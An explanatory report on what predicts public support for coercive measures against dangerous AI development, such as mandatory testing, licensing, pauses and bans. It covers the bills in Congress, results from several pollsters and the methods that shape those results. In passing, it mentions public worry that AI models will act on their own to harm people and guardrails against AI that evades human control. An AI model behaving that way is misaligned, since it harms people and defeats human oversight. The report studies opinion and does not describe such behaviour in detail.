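# What Predicts Public Support for Coercive Measures Against Dangerous AI Development

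## Coercive measures and how support for them is measured

A coercive measure is a rule on AI development that binds developers whether or not they agree, backed by penalties, denial of resources or force. In the United States, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have mostly written their own safety rules. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress proposed binding rules, ranging from compulsory tests to prison terms for building certain kinds of AI system, and polling firms asked the public about such proposals.

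A "coercive" measure here is one that people or companies must comply with. The word implies no disapproval, since a speed limit is coercive in the same sense. The AI Policy Institute's poll *AI Toplines* (2026) presented respondents with a voluntary measure and a coercive one. Under "voluntary review", companies could choose to let the federal government test their models before release, and under "required review", they would have to.

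### Six measures, from mildest to harshest

The measures fall on a rough scale of severity, ordered by how much freedom each one takes away.

1. Mandatory testing: a government agency compels the developers of the largest models to submit them for tests before release, and fines those that refuse.
2. Licensing: a regulator compels developers to get approval before they build or release an advanced model, and keeps unapproved models off the market.
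3. Compute restriction: a government compels chip makers, cloud companies and data center builders to withhold the hardware that advanced AI needs, and those that disobey lose their permits or face prosecution.
4. Pause: a government compels every developer in its territory to stop work above some level of capability for a time, and punishes those that carry on with fines, closure or prison.
5. Ban: a government forbids every developer in its territory to build a class of AI systems, permanently or until stated conditions are met, again on pain of fines, closure or prison.
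6. Enforcement against foreign developers: one government, or several together, compels companies and states beyond its borders by cutting off chips, by trade sanctions or, at the far end, by sabotage or military force.

Real proposals often combine these steps, but a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is a fairly pure case of mandatory testing. The bill would require developers to submit systems above a set threshold of computing power to a Department of Energy program before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

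Testing becomes licensing when the evaluator can block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that requires pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing office. This is testing, though it may sound stricter in a survey question, because CAISI could not block a release and the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute adds that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with new models.

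Something close to licensing also exists without a statute. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, until the Trump administration cleared a broad launch in July. OpenAI's consent was formally voluntary, but the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the company had seen how the administration used export controls against its rival Anthropic. So a respondent who hears about "government approval" in late 2026 may be judging current practice as much as a proposal.

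Unlike the other measures, compute restrictions reach AI developers through their suppliers. The Commerce Department attaches license terms to sales of advanced chips to China and caps shipments at half of each chip's US sales. Critics quoted by Lawfare, a national security law publication, doubt that the terms are enforceable, because buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress enacts a broad AI safety law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill would also forbid exports of AI chips to any country without similar protections, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, on Sanders's office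 website.

Pollsters blur the distinction between a pause and a ban more than any other. The AI Policy Institute offered respondents an option labeled "Ban" that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research had shown such systems to be safe. Another pollster could have called the same policy a pause. The label alone can change people's answers, so readers need the full text of the question to interpret any figure for "support for a ban".

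### The bills in Congress

Polls from the second half of 2026 refer to a handful of federal proposals by name or paraphrase. None was law in early December 2026.

The harshest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said on September 3 they would introduce. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a review process in place, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Companies that defy it would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Within days, the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about the proposal, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

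How that bill defines superintelligence and treats foreign developers matters for interpreting polls about it. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Voters who picture a machine far beyond human ability may therefore be endorsing a law with a much wider reach than they expect. For foreign developers, the summary lists international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. It specifies no penalty for a foreign laboratory that goes ahead anyway, and it does not mention force.

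Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service's copy of the announcement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime in which developers of advanced models would need approval before release and independent organizations would do the checking. In September, Schiff had called for a law that puts independent monitors inside every AI company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

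The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, released its outline on November 19. It includes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues rate it as stronger than MONITOR because government evaluators would work inside the companies and CAISI could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

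A further bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, is milder and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill's July version defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This definition excludes almost everyone who works with AI, which survey questions about "AI companies" rarely make clear.

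### How pollsters ask

The examples that follow use invented numbers.

In a support-or-oppose question, the pollster presents one proposal and asks whether the respondent favors it. If 70 of 100 people say yes to a license for advanced AI, the pollster learns that they find a license acceptable, but not what they would give up for it or whether they would prefer something else. The AI Policy Institute often includes a sentence of argument from supporters and one from opponents before asking. This makes the question fairer, but respondents are still not asked to compare the proposal with an alternative.

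A forced-choice question makes people choose between policies. If the same 100 people had to choose between a license and compulsory testing, 40 might pick the license and 60 the testing. This is consistent with the earlier result if at least 30 people find a license acceptable but prefer testing. The result of a forced choice depends on which options are paired. The institute's June 2026 poll paired its "Ban" with no regulation in one question and with mandatory safety guardrails in another, and the share who chose the ban in one question can't be inferred from the share in the other.

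Neither format shows why people answer as they do, so researchers use randomized wording experiments. They might randomly assign 1,000 people to two groups of 500, then ask one group about a pause and the other about a pause "even if China continues". If support is 65% in the first group and 50% in the second, the added words caused the 15-point drop, give or take about six points of random error, because random assignment made the groups otherwise similar.

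A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Each respondent sees two policy packages side by side and picks one, then repeats this with new pairs. One package might combine a new agency, prison terms and no Chinese participation, while the other combines the Commerce Department, fines and a treaty with China. A computer selects each feature at random. If people choose packages with fines 55% of the time and packages with prison terms 45% of the time, switching from fines to prison lowers the chance that a package is chosen by ten percentage points, averaged over all the other features. This measures relative appeal, and respondents must choose a package even if they dislike both, so a package chosen 55% of the time does not necessarily have 55% support.

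Regression looks for patterns in answers that people have already given. The analyst fits an equation such as

support = a + b₁ × perceived risk + b₂ × trust in government + error

and chooses the values of a, b₁ and b₂ that bring the equation closest to the data. Researchers often rescale the variables into standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, so that they can compare predictors that started out on different scales. A standardized coefficient of 0.3 on perceived risk then means this: among people with equal trust in government, those who are one standard deviation more worried are on average 0.3 standard deviations more supportive. If perceived risk were the only predictor, a coefficient of 0.3 would account for 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in support. That is a respectable figure in opinion research, and it leaves 91% to other things. For yes-or-no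 answers analysts often report an odds ratio instead. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds, for example from one-to-one (50% support) to two-to-one (67%).

In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people more than once. Suppose 60 of 100 people favor a pause in March and 60 favor it in September. Two polls of different people would show no change, but a panel might show that 15 supporters had become opponents and 15 opponents had become supporters, which would mean that support among the majority was much less firm.

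### Who answers

For a probability sample, pollsters draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so that everyone on it has a known chance of selection. An opt-in sample consists of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually online and for small rewards. Opt-in samples are cheap and fast. Pollsters then weight the responses, counting some more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Weighting cannot correct for differences that pollsters do not measure. People who join web panels may well be more comfortable with technology than people who never would, which could bias results on questions about AI, though the direction of the bias is hard to guess.

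The margin of error is how far a survey result is likely to differ from the true value because of random sampling alone. For a simple random sample of n people and a share p, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 50%. The 95% confidence interval extends from one margin below the result to one margin above it. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large.

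The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels on June 10 and 11, 2026, and weighted them by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether they passed attention checks. The standard formula gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for a sample of that size. The institute reports 4.2, probably because heavy weighting made the sample only as precise as an unweighted one of about 540 people. The margin is roughly 7 points for Republicans, who made up about a third of the sample. It is about 10 points for a gap between Republicans and a group of equal size, so many of the party differences reported in headlines could be sampling error. The formula also assumes random selection, which an opt-in panel does not have. The reported margin is therefore a best case that leaves out bias from who signed up and from the wording of the questions.

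### Answers that overstate opinion

Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, out of politeness, haste or lack of interest, and this affects agree-or-disagree questions most. The same June poll used this format to ask whether AI companies should not build smarter-than-human systems "until they can demonstrate they can control them". A careful researcher would check for this tendency by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If, for example, 70% agree that the government should pause AI and 45% of a matching group agree that it should not, the two shares add up to 115%, which suggests that at least 15% of people would have agreed with either statement. Another item in the poll asked for one answer to two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. A respondent who doubts the risk but agrees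 that Congress has this duty cannot answer accurately.

People also make up opinions on the spot. Few have thought about compute thresholds or pre-deployment evaluations before a pollster calls, yet most will answer based on whatever comes to mind, such as a recent news story, a feeling about technology companies, or a word in the question. Researchers can detect this by asking about a law that does not exist. Offering a "not sure" option, as the institute's policy questions do, reduces the number of such answers. Improvised opinions may still reflect real attitudes toward corporations or risk, but they shift easily with wording and are weak evidence of what the same people would think after a campaign with advertisements on both sides.

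### Prediction and cause

A variable predicts support if knowing it improves a guess about who is in favor, and it causes support if changing it would change people's minds. Suppose a regression finds that people who distrust AI companies are more likely to favor a ban. Distrust may be the cause, or losing a job may have produced both the distrust and the support for a ban, in which case restoring trust would not reduce that support. People who already favor a ban may also seek out stories that make the companies look bad, and come to distrust them as a result. The link can even come from the survey format, because if both questions ask for agreement with a statement, people who agree with everything will score high on both.

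If the survey asked about job loss, adding it to the equation deals with that one rival explanation, but not with influences that nobody measured. A panel can show whether distrust rose before support did, although some third event could still have moved distrust first and support later. Random assignment is the strongest remedy. Researchers can randomize what a question mentions, such as a penalty, a party leader's endorsement or a Chinese refusal to take part, but they cannot randomize a person's party or years of experience with technology companies. A campaigner can use the coefficients on predictors like these to decide whom to approach, but not to work out what would persuade them.

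## How much support pauses, bans and licensing have

Most people say yes when a pollster asks about a single proposal to pause, ban or license advanced AI. In the polls below, support ranges from 60% to 79%.

Three American polls asked about a pause. Data for Progress asked about the Sanders–Casar bill in September 2026. A year earlier, the survey company Verasight had asked about a temporary pause at its own expense and published the result in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned for a six-month pause in 2023, hired the firm Bryson Gillette for the survey in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute summarized the survey in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

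The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked the most careful question about licensing in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The question concerns AI programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage, so it covers everyday software more than the most powerful models. The AI Policy Institute asked about a government approval board in a poll for the news site Transformer. The advocacy group Public Citizen includes that poll in its list, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026).

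The British figures come from YouGov polls for ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence. The sources are ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (2025) and ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023).

The table goes from the mildest measure to the harshest. Quotation marks show words from the question or from the source's description of it.

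| Measure | What the pollster asked about | Result | Sample and date | Pollster and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy regulation | "Slow, heavily regulated" development of AI | 73% for; 12% against strong regulation | 2,000 US adults, September 29–October 5, 2025 | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute |
| Licensing | Tests that AI programs for important decisions must pass before general use | 79% for, 20% against | 1,202 US adults, July 30–August 7, 2025 | Program for Public Consultation |
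| Licensing | Safety standards and "mandatory pre-deployment approval from a government board" | 73% for | US, January 2025 | AI Policy Institute, in Public Citizen |
| Licensing | "A licensing regime" | 71% for | Britain, 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI |
| Slowdown or pause | "Halting the quick development of superintelligence" | 73% for | Britain, 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI |
| Pause | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI, pending proof of safety | 64% for | 2,000 US adults, September 29–October 5, 2025 | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute |
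| Pause | A "temporary pause" on "AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% for, 16% against, 17% not sure | 1,509 US adults, July 30–August 4, 2025 | Verasight |
| Ban | A ban on developing "smarter-than-human" models | 60% for | 2,344 British adults, reported February 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI, in Slashdot |
| Ban by treaty | "An international treaty to ban 'smarter-than-human' AI" | 60% for | Britain, October 18–19, 2023 | YouGov for ControlAI |
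| Pause and permanent ban | The Sanders–Casar proposal | 68% for, 25% against | More than 1,300 US likely voters, September 2026 | Data for Progress, in Common Dreams |

Differences between rows are hard to interpret when the country, year and pollster all change, so comparisons within one survey are safer. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% supported heavy regulation and 64% supported an immediate pause. In YouGov's British survey, 71% supported licensing and 60% supported a ban. In this format, harsher measures lose roughly ten points of support but keep a majority.

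The Sanders–Casar result does not fit that pattern, since the harshest proposal in the table got 68%. One reason may be that the proposal combines a pause with a permanent ban, so voters who wanted the pause but had doubts about the ban could give only one answer to both. Common Dreams paraphrases the question, so it is unclear whether Data for Progress mentioned the bill's sponsors or its prison terms. AI was also in the news, as OpenAI had released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But that can't explain much of the result, because Verasight found 67% support for a pause a year earlier.

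Verasight also measured how strongly people felt about the pause. About 36% of adults strongly favored it and 31% somewhat favored it, while 11% somewhat opposed it and 5% strongly opposed it. Strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by about seven to one, but nearly half of all supporters only somewhat favored the pause.

### Slower, but not stopped

In the same month as the Data for Progress poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This looks like the opposite of what Data for Progress found.

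The two results conflict less than they seem to. A temporary pause is one way of slowing down, and many respondents probably see it that way. A person can also want slower progress in general and no superintelligence.

A minority of Americans reject AI altogether. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. About 27% agreed that it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, 50% disagreed and 24% took neither side. 61% said they supported research that involves AI. The researchers had described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations, which are very different from the systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

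The Future of Life Institute's survey found more opposition to developing "superhuman" AI than "expert-level" AI. It defined expert-level AI as autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across many tasks, and superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Given several options for how development should proceed, 17% of respondents said that companies should never develop expert-level AI, and 30% said the same of superhuman AI. Another 34% wanted superhuman AI only after proof that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted either type "as quickly as possible".

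The 30% is the best available estimate of Americans' support for a permanent ban when they are offered other options. It is about half of what YouGov found in Britain with a yes-or-no question. The 30% and the 34% add up to 64%, the same figure that the institute reports for an immediate pause, but the two totals come from separate questions and news stories can easily confuse them. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) likewise found that most voters prefer safety measures to an outright ban.

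Respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey rated each approach to AI development separately, so they could support several at once. Since 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development and 64% backed an immediate pause, at least 37% backed both. Some of them may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterward, while others were probably agreeing with anything that sounded cautious.

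One group's answers support the second explanation. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 15% of them, about 300 people, scored low. An immediate pause was the second most popular approach in this group. Yet 39% of the group supported unrestricted development, among the highest shares of any group. At least some of these answers can't reflect a settled view.

Respondents also rated reasons for and against building advanced AI, and the order of the published report suggests they did so before answering the policy questions. If so, reading about risks such as human extinction may have made them more cautious than people who had not seen these reasons, while reading about benefits such as curing diseases would have tended to make them less cautious.

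An independent British figure is consistent with ControlAI's. *2024 State of AI UK* (2024), on the website of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that warns against heavy AI regulation, reports that 21% of British adults thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea. The survey also found that 40% did not know leading AI companies were trying to do so. That is a reason for caution about polls on banning superintelligence, since many respondents may be hearing for the first time that anyone wants to build it.

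### Do advocates get higher numbers?

Advocacy groups paid for many of these polls and have an interest in finding large majorities. But their figures are no higher than those of news organizations, universities and other pollsters on similar questions, which suggests that sponsorship did not inflate the results.

In February 2026, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Associated Press and the research organization NORC found almost the same share in the fall, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports. Alex Bores, a New York politician whose unsuccessful run for Congress the AI industry opposed, launched an advocacy organization on AI in September 2026. In a poll for that organization, only half of the 1,502 registered voters said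 AI was moving too fast, according to Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026).

Other pollsters asked people to weigh caution against speed:

- Fox News found in December 2025 that eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach and two in ten favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, as Balara (2025) reported.
- In a May 2025 poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, and 23% wanted them to move quickly (Axios' *Americans to business* (2025)).
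- Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on America's technological lead, found that 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, according to Public Citizen.
- At Rutgers, 59% favored strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation (Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026)).
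- The advocacy group Demand Progress got the lowest figure: 54% for more oversight even if AI progress is slower, 23% for faster progress with less oversight, and 23% unsure (Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025)).

Much of this spread seems to come from how the pollsters treated people without an opinion. The two sides in the Axios poll add up to 100%, with no undecided respondents. Demand Progress offered "unsure", and almost a quarter of respondents chose it. Among those who took a side, 70% wanted more oversight, and the same calculation gives 70% for Rutgers. Dropping one answer option can therefore move a figure from the fifties to the seventies.

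The same holds for specific policies. The University of Maryland found 79% support for compulsory testing with a power to refuse approval, higher than the 73% the AI Policy Institute found for an approval board. Verasight found 67% support for a pause, slightly higher than the Future of Life Institute's 64%. These comparisons are inexact because the wording, samples and dates differ. Still, if advocates were getting much higher support through slanted questions, at least one of the four comparisons should show it.

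Sponsorship can also have a less visible effect on which results are published and which policies are tested. If an advocacy group withholds a disappointing result, the published polls will look more favorable than the full set. News organizations and universities have mostly asked about speed, priorities and how strict the rules should be. In the table, every yes-or-no result on a ban comes from ControlAI's polling or from Data for Progress, so there is no neutral check on the harshest measures, where one would be most useful.

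Advocates' summaries can also go beyond their evidence. Public Citizen writes that American voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but most of the polls it lists show support for rules and a slower pace rather than opposition to AI itself. Eom and colleagues found 61% support for AI research, which directly contradicts Public Citizen's claim.

### What the questions leave out

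A law that pauses AI development needs penalties, an enforcer, an end point and some way of dealing with the costs. Poll questions include very little of this.

No pause question in the table is known to mention a penalty. Verasight's question said that "some experts have proposed" the pause, which lends the idea authority, but didn't say what would happen to a company that ignored it. In the Maryland question, a program that failed its tests would stay out of general use, but the question included no punishment for a company that released it anyway. Support might hold if fines or prison terms were added, but there is no way to know from these polls.

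Who would enforce a rule matters because many people doubt that the government can do it. In a May 2026 poll of 2,064 American adults, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI (CBS News/YouGov, 2026, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*). The same month, Fox News surveyed 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. Four in five put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, but only 51% said the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, slightly fewer than the 54% who said the same of the tech industry (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Some voters may therefore favor a rule in principle but dislike the agency that would carry it out. Yet 74% of respondents told Quinnipiac University (2026)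 that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

The pause questions are also vague about time, so one supporter may have six months in mind and another a permanent halt. Verasight's pause would last until stronger regulations exist, and the Future of Life Institute's until AI is safe beyond doubt. Congress could meet the first condition by passing one law, but researchers might never meet the second, in which case the pause would become a ban.

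Cost is the only one of these omissions that a pollster has partly corrected. Before asking for a final answer, the Program for Public Consultation showed respondents five arguments for compulsory testing and five against it. One opposing argument warned that companies would pass the cost on to consumers and that people could lose many of AI's benefits, and 60% of respondents called it convincing. Between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing, compared with 77% to 84% for the supporting arguments. In the end, 79% favored the proposal.

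This is the best evidence in the table that support can withstand criticism, though it concerns a fairly mild measure. It also shows that many supporters can be ambivalent even when overall support is high. The first supporting argument convinced 83% and the first opposing argument 60%, so at least 43% of respondents found both convincing. The program then asked people to rate the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Only 70% gave it a 6 or more, so at least nine percentage points of the 79% support came from people who found the proposal no better than tolerable.

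Even here, respondents read about slower innovation and higher prices without being given an amount or told which products would arrive late. The Gallup and Demand Progress questions mention only slower AI development as a downside, and the many Americans who already think AI is moving too fast may not see it as one.

### Reading a figure near two-thirds

About two-thirds of Americans support a pause, about half of them strongly and half somewhat, while between a sixth and a quarter oppose it. Pollsters with different sponsors and methods have repeatedly found this majority, and it is too large to be due to sampling error.

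The figure shows that people would accept a pause as the pollster described it, usually a temporary one with a sympathetic purpose and no stated cost. A legislator could reasonably conclude that most voters want slower development and government checks on safety, and that few would object to a pause when they first heard of it. Only 30% chose "never" when the Future of Life Institute offered other answers, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of voters want to ban superintelligence forever. These polls also don't show how many people would still support a pause that came with prison terms, a federal enforcer and a financial cost.

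## How the alternatives on offer change the answer

Nearly all the majorities above come from questions about one proposal at a time. In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute also asked the same 1,007 likely voters to compare several pairs of policies. Of these voters, 63% chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards.

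### What the voters chose between

The central questions involved three policies. "No regulation" would put no new requirements on AI developers and leave users solely responsible for illegal activity. "Regulatory guardrails" would require companies to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, including guardrails against extreme risks such as the use of AI to make bioweapons and AI that evades human control. "Ban" was the temporary measure described earlier, which would stop work on systems more powerful than existing ones.

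The institute presented these policies to respondents two at a time. It did the same with different kinds of government review and with different rules for data centers in the respondent's own community.

| Stricter option | Chose it | Milder option | Chose it | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | 78% | No regulation | 8% | 14% |
| Ban | 63% | No regulation | 17% | 19% |
| Ban | 21% | Guardrails | 66% | 13% |
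| Required review before release | 65% | Voluntary review | 22% | 14% |
| Government-led safety standards | 62% | Company-led standards | 24% | 14% |
| No new local data centers | 57% | Local data centers, no AI rules | 21% | 22% |
| Local data centers with AI guardrails | 73% | Local data centers, no AI rules | 6% | 20% |
| No new local data centers | 38% | Local data centers with AI guardrails | 47% | 15% |

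The 42-point drop in support for the ban is about ten times the survey's margin of error. Differences between samples can't explain it, because the same people answered both questions. The two questions also described the ban in almost the same words.

Guardrails are as compulsory as a ban, so their popularity here shows support for binding rules in general. Voters also preferred required review to voluntary review by almost three to one. This comparison is the clearest test of support for compulsion, because the two options differ in little else.

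Two of the institute's support-or-oppose questions also suggest that compulsion does not reduce support. The existing arrangement, in which companies let government experts test their models, had 59% support, while a bill that would require safety tests before release had 71%. But the questions also differed in other ways. The first quoted critics who warned of government influence over private companies, and the second mentioned tests to stop "bad actors" from turning AI into a weapon.

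The majority for binding rules is smaller when the alternative is voluntary or company-led oversight than when it is no regulation. Guardrails got 78% against no regulation, while required review got 65% against voluntary review and government-led standards got 62% against company-led ones. The share choosing the alternative rose from 8% to 24%. So some people who reject having no rules are content to let companies regulate themselves.

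### Why 82% and 21% can both be right

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. Only 21% chose a temporary ban when guardrails were also an option, even though the statement sounds like support for one. Because 66% chose guardrails, at least 48% of the sample must have agreed with the statement and also preferred guardrails to the ban (82% + 66% = 148%).

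Part of the 82% probably comes from people who agree with whatever they read. The institute did not test for this by presenting the opposite statement, but researchers at the Sentience Institute did in 2023. They asked 1,099 American adults whether they agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and with the same sentence beginning "I oppose" (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). Among those with an opinion, 71% agreed with the first and 37% with the second, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. These add up to 108%, so at least roughly 8% agreed with both.

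The average scores also suggest a mild bias. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 7, so two answers that mirrored each other perfectly would add up to 8. The averages in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) are 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, an excess of 0.15 points per statement.

A simple way to correct for people's tendency to agree is to average the 71% who agreed with the supportive statement and the 63% who disagreed with the opposing one. This gives 67%, four points below the original 71%. Even a correction three times as large would leave the institute's 82% at 70%, so the tendency to agree cannot account for most of the gap.

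Whether a question includes opposing arguments may still affect the answer. The institute's three agree-or-disagree statements, which included no opposing argument, got between 82% and 86% agreement. Its eight support-or-oppose questions, which all quoted supporters and critics, got between 55% and 71% support. The 82% comes from the type of question that drew the most agreement in the survey, but the policies also differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the arguments.

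#### A ban as second choice

A better explanation is that many voters like guardrails most, a ban second and no regulation least. Imagine 100 voters with fixed preferences:

- 21 put the ban first and guardrails second.
- 42 put guardrails first and the ban second.
- 15 put guardrails first and no regulation second.
- 8 put no regulation first and guardrails second.
- 14 are unsure about everything.

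These imaginary voters would choose guardrails over no regulation by 78 to 8, the ban over no regulation by 63 to 23, and guardrails over the ban by 65 to 21. The real results were 78 to 8, 63 to 17, and 66 to 21. The institute did not ask people to rank all three policies, so the real rankings may be messier. But the example shows that voters could produce results like these without being confused or changing their minds. Two-thirds of the ban's supporters in the second pairing could be people who preferred guardrails, which that pairing did not offer.

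The order of the questions may have raised support for the ban. In the published questionnaire, the choice between guardrails and no regulation comes first. If voters answered in that order, they had just read about guardrails when they reached a question that offered a ban but not guardrails, and some may have picked the ban as the closest option to guardrails.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, interprets support for the ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That fits most of the 63%, but not the 21% who wanted the ban even when guardrails were an option. Voters' second choices can also matter a great deal in politics. The 63% is the relevant figure if Congress fails to pass safety standards and the choice becomes a ban or nothing, while the 21% is relevant if a standards bill and a ban compete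 for votes. The 68% for the Sanders–Casar bill came from a question about that bill alone, so it cannot show how many voters would still prefer it to a milder law.

An earlier poll by the institute found the same order of preferences. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that the institute surveyed 1,228 people in January 2025. Given a choice between a ban on more powerful systems and no regulation, 48% preferred the ban and 18% preferred no regulation. The 73% support for a government approval board, cited earlier as a figure for licensing, comes from the same poll. It also depended on the alternative, since only 7% preferred no regulation and voters were not offered a milder rule.

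#### What people took "ban" to mean

The statement that 82% accepted and the ban that 21% chose are also different policies. The statement covers systems "smarter than humans", while the ban covers everything more powerful than what exists today, including slightly better coding assistants and medical tools. Someone can easily want to stop smarter-than-human systems and still allow those tools. The statement is also about what companies should do and doesn't mention a law.

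More importantly, the guardrails option already covers the statement's demand, since it would require models to include guardrails against evading human control. A voter who wants companies to prove they can control AI could reasonably conclude that guardrails would achieve this without stopping progress. If so, the 82% and the 66% reflect the same preference.

The word "ban" seems to matter less. The institute's "Ban" got 63% against no regulation, slightly below the 67% Verasight found for a "temporary pause" with no rival policy. If the word put many people off, the gap should be wider. This is only a rough check, because the two surveys were ten months apart and described different systems. A randomized wording experiment could settle whether the word affects support.

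These explanations can all be true, but their effects differ in size. Agreement bias probably accounts for a few percentage points. The ranking of the three policies accounts for the drop from 63% to 21%. The guardrails option promises control, which largely explains why people who want control reject a ban.

### The same drop, but smaller, for data centers

The data center questions use the same design with a measure that is easier to picture, a ban on new data centers in the respondent's community. The ban was worded the same way both times, but 57% supported it when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails.

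When guardrails were offered as an alternative, the data center ban kept two-thirds of its support, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only one-third. One likely reason is that the guardrails in the data center questions solve less of the problem. They covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers who lose their jobs, none of which would lower the electricity bill or the noise for someone living next door. The AI guardrails addressed the dangers that might lead someone to favor a ban on powerful AI.

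That suggests that alternatives generally draw support away from a ban to the extent that people believe they would fix what worries them. The institute could test this by adding a promise about power prices to the data center guardrails. It would also help to know how many voters believe safety guardrails would work.

### Adding a counterargument or a cost

People's answers change far more when a survey offers a rival policy than when it presents an opposing argument. The best evidence is from spring 2023, after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing large AI systems. The polling firm YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults about the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of these adults, 69% supported such a pause and 13% opposed it.

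The firm soon repeated the question in three versions, each for a separate group of people. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reports that support was 58% for the version with no argument, 60% for the version with a short statement of opposition, and 61% for the third. Hearing the opposing argument therefore made almost no difference.

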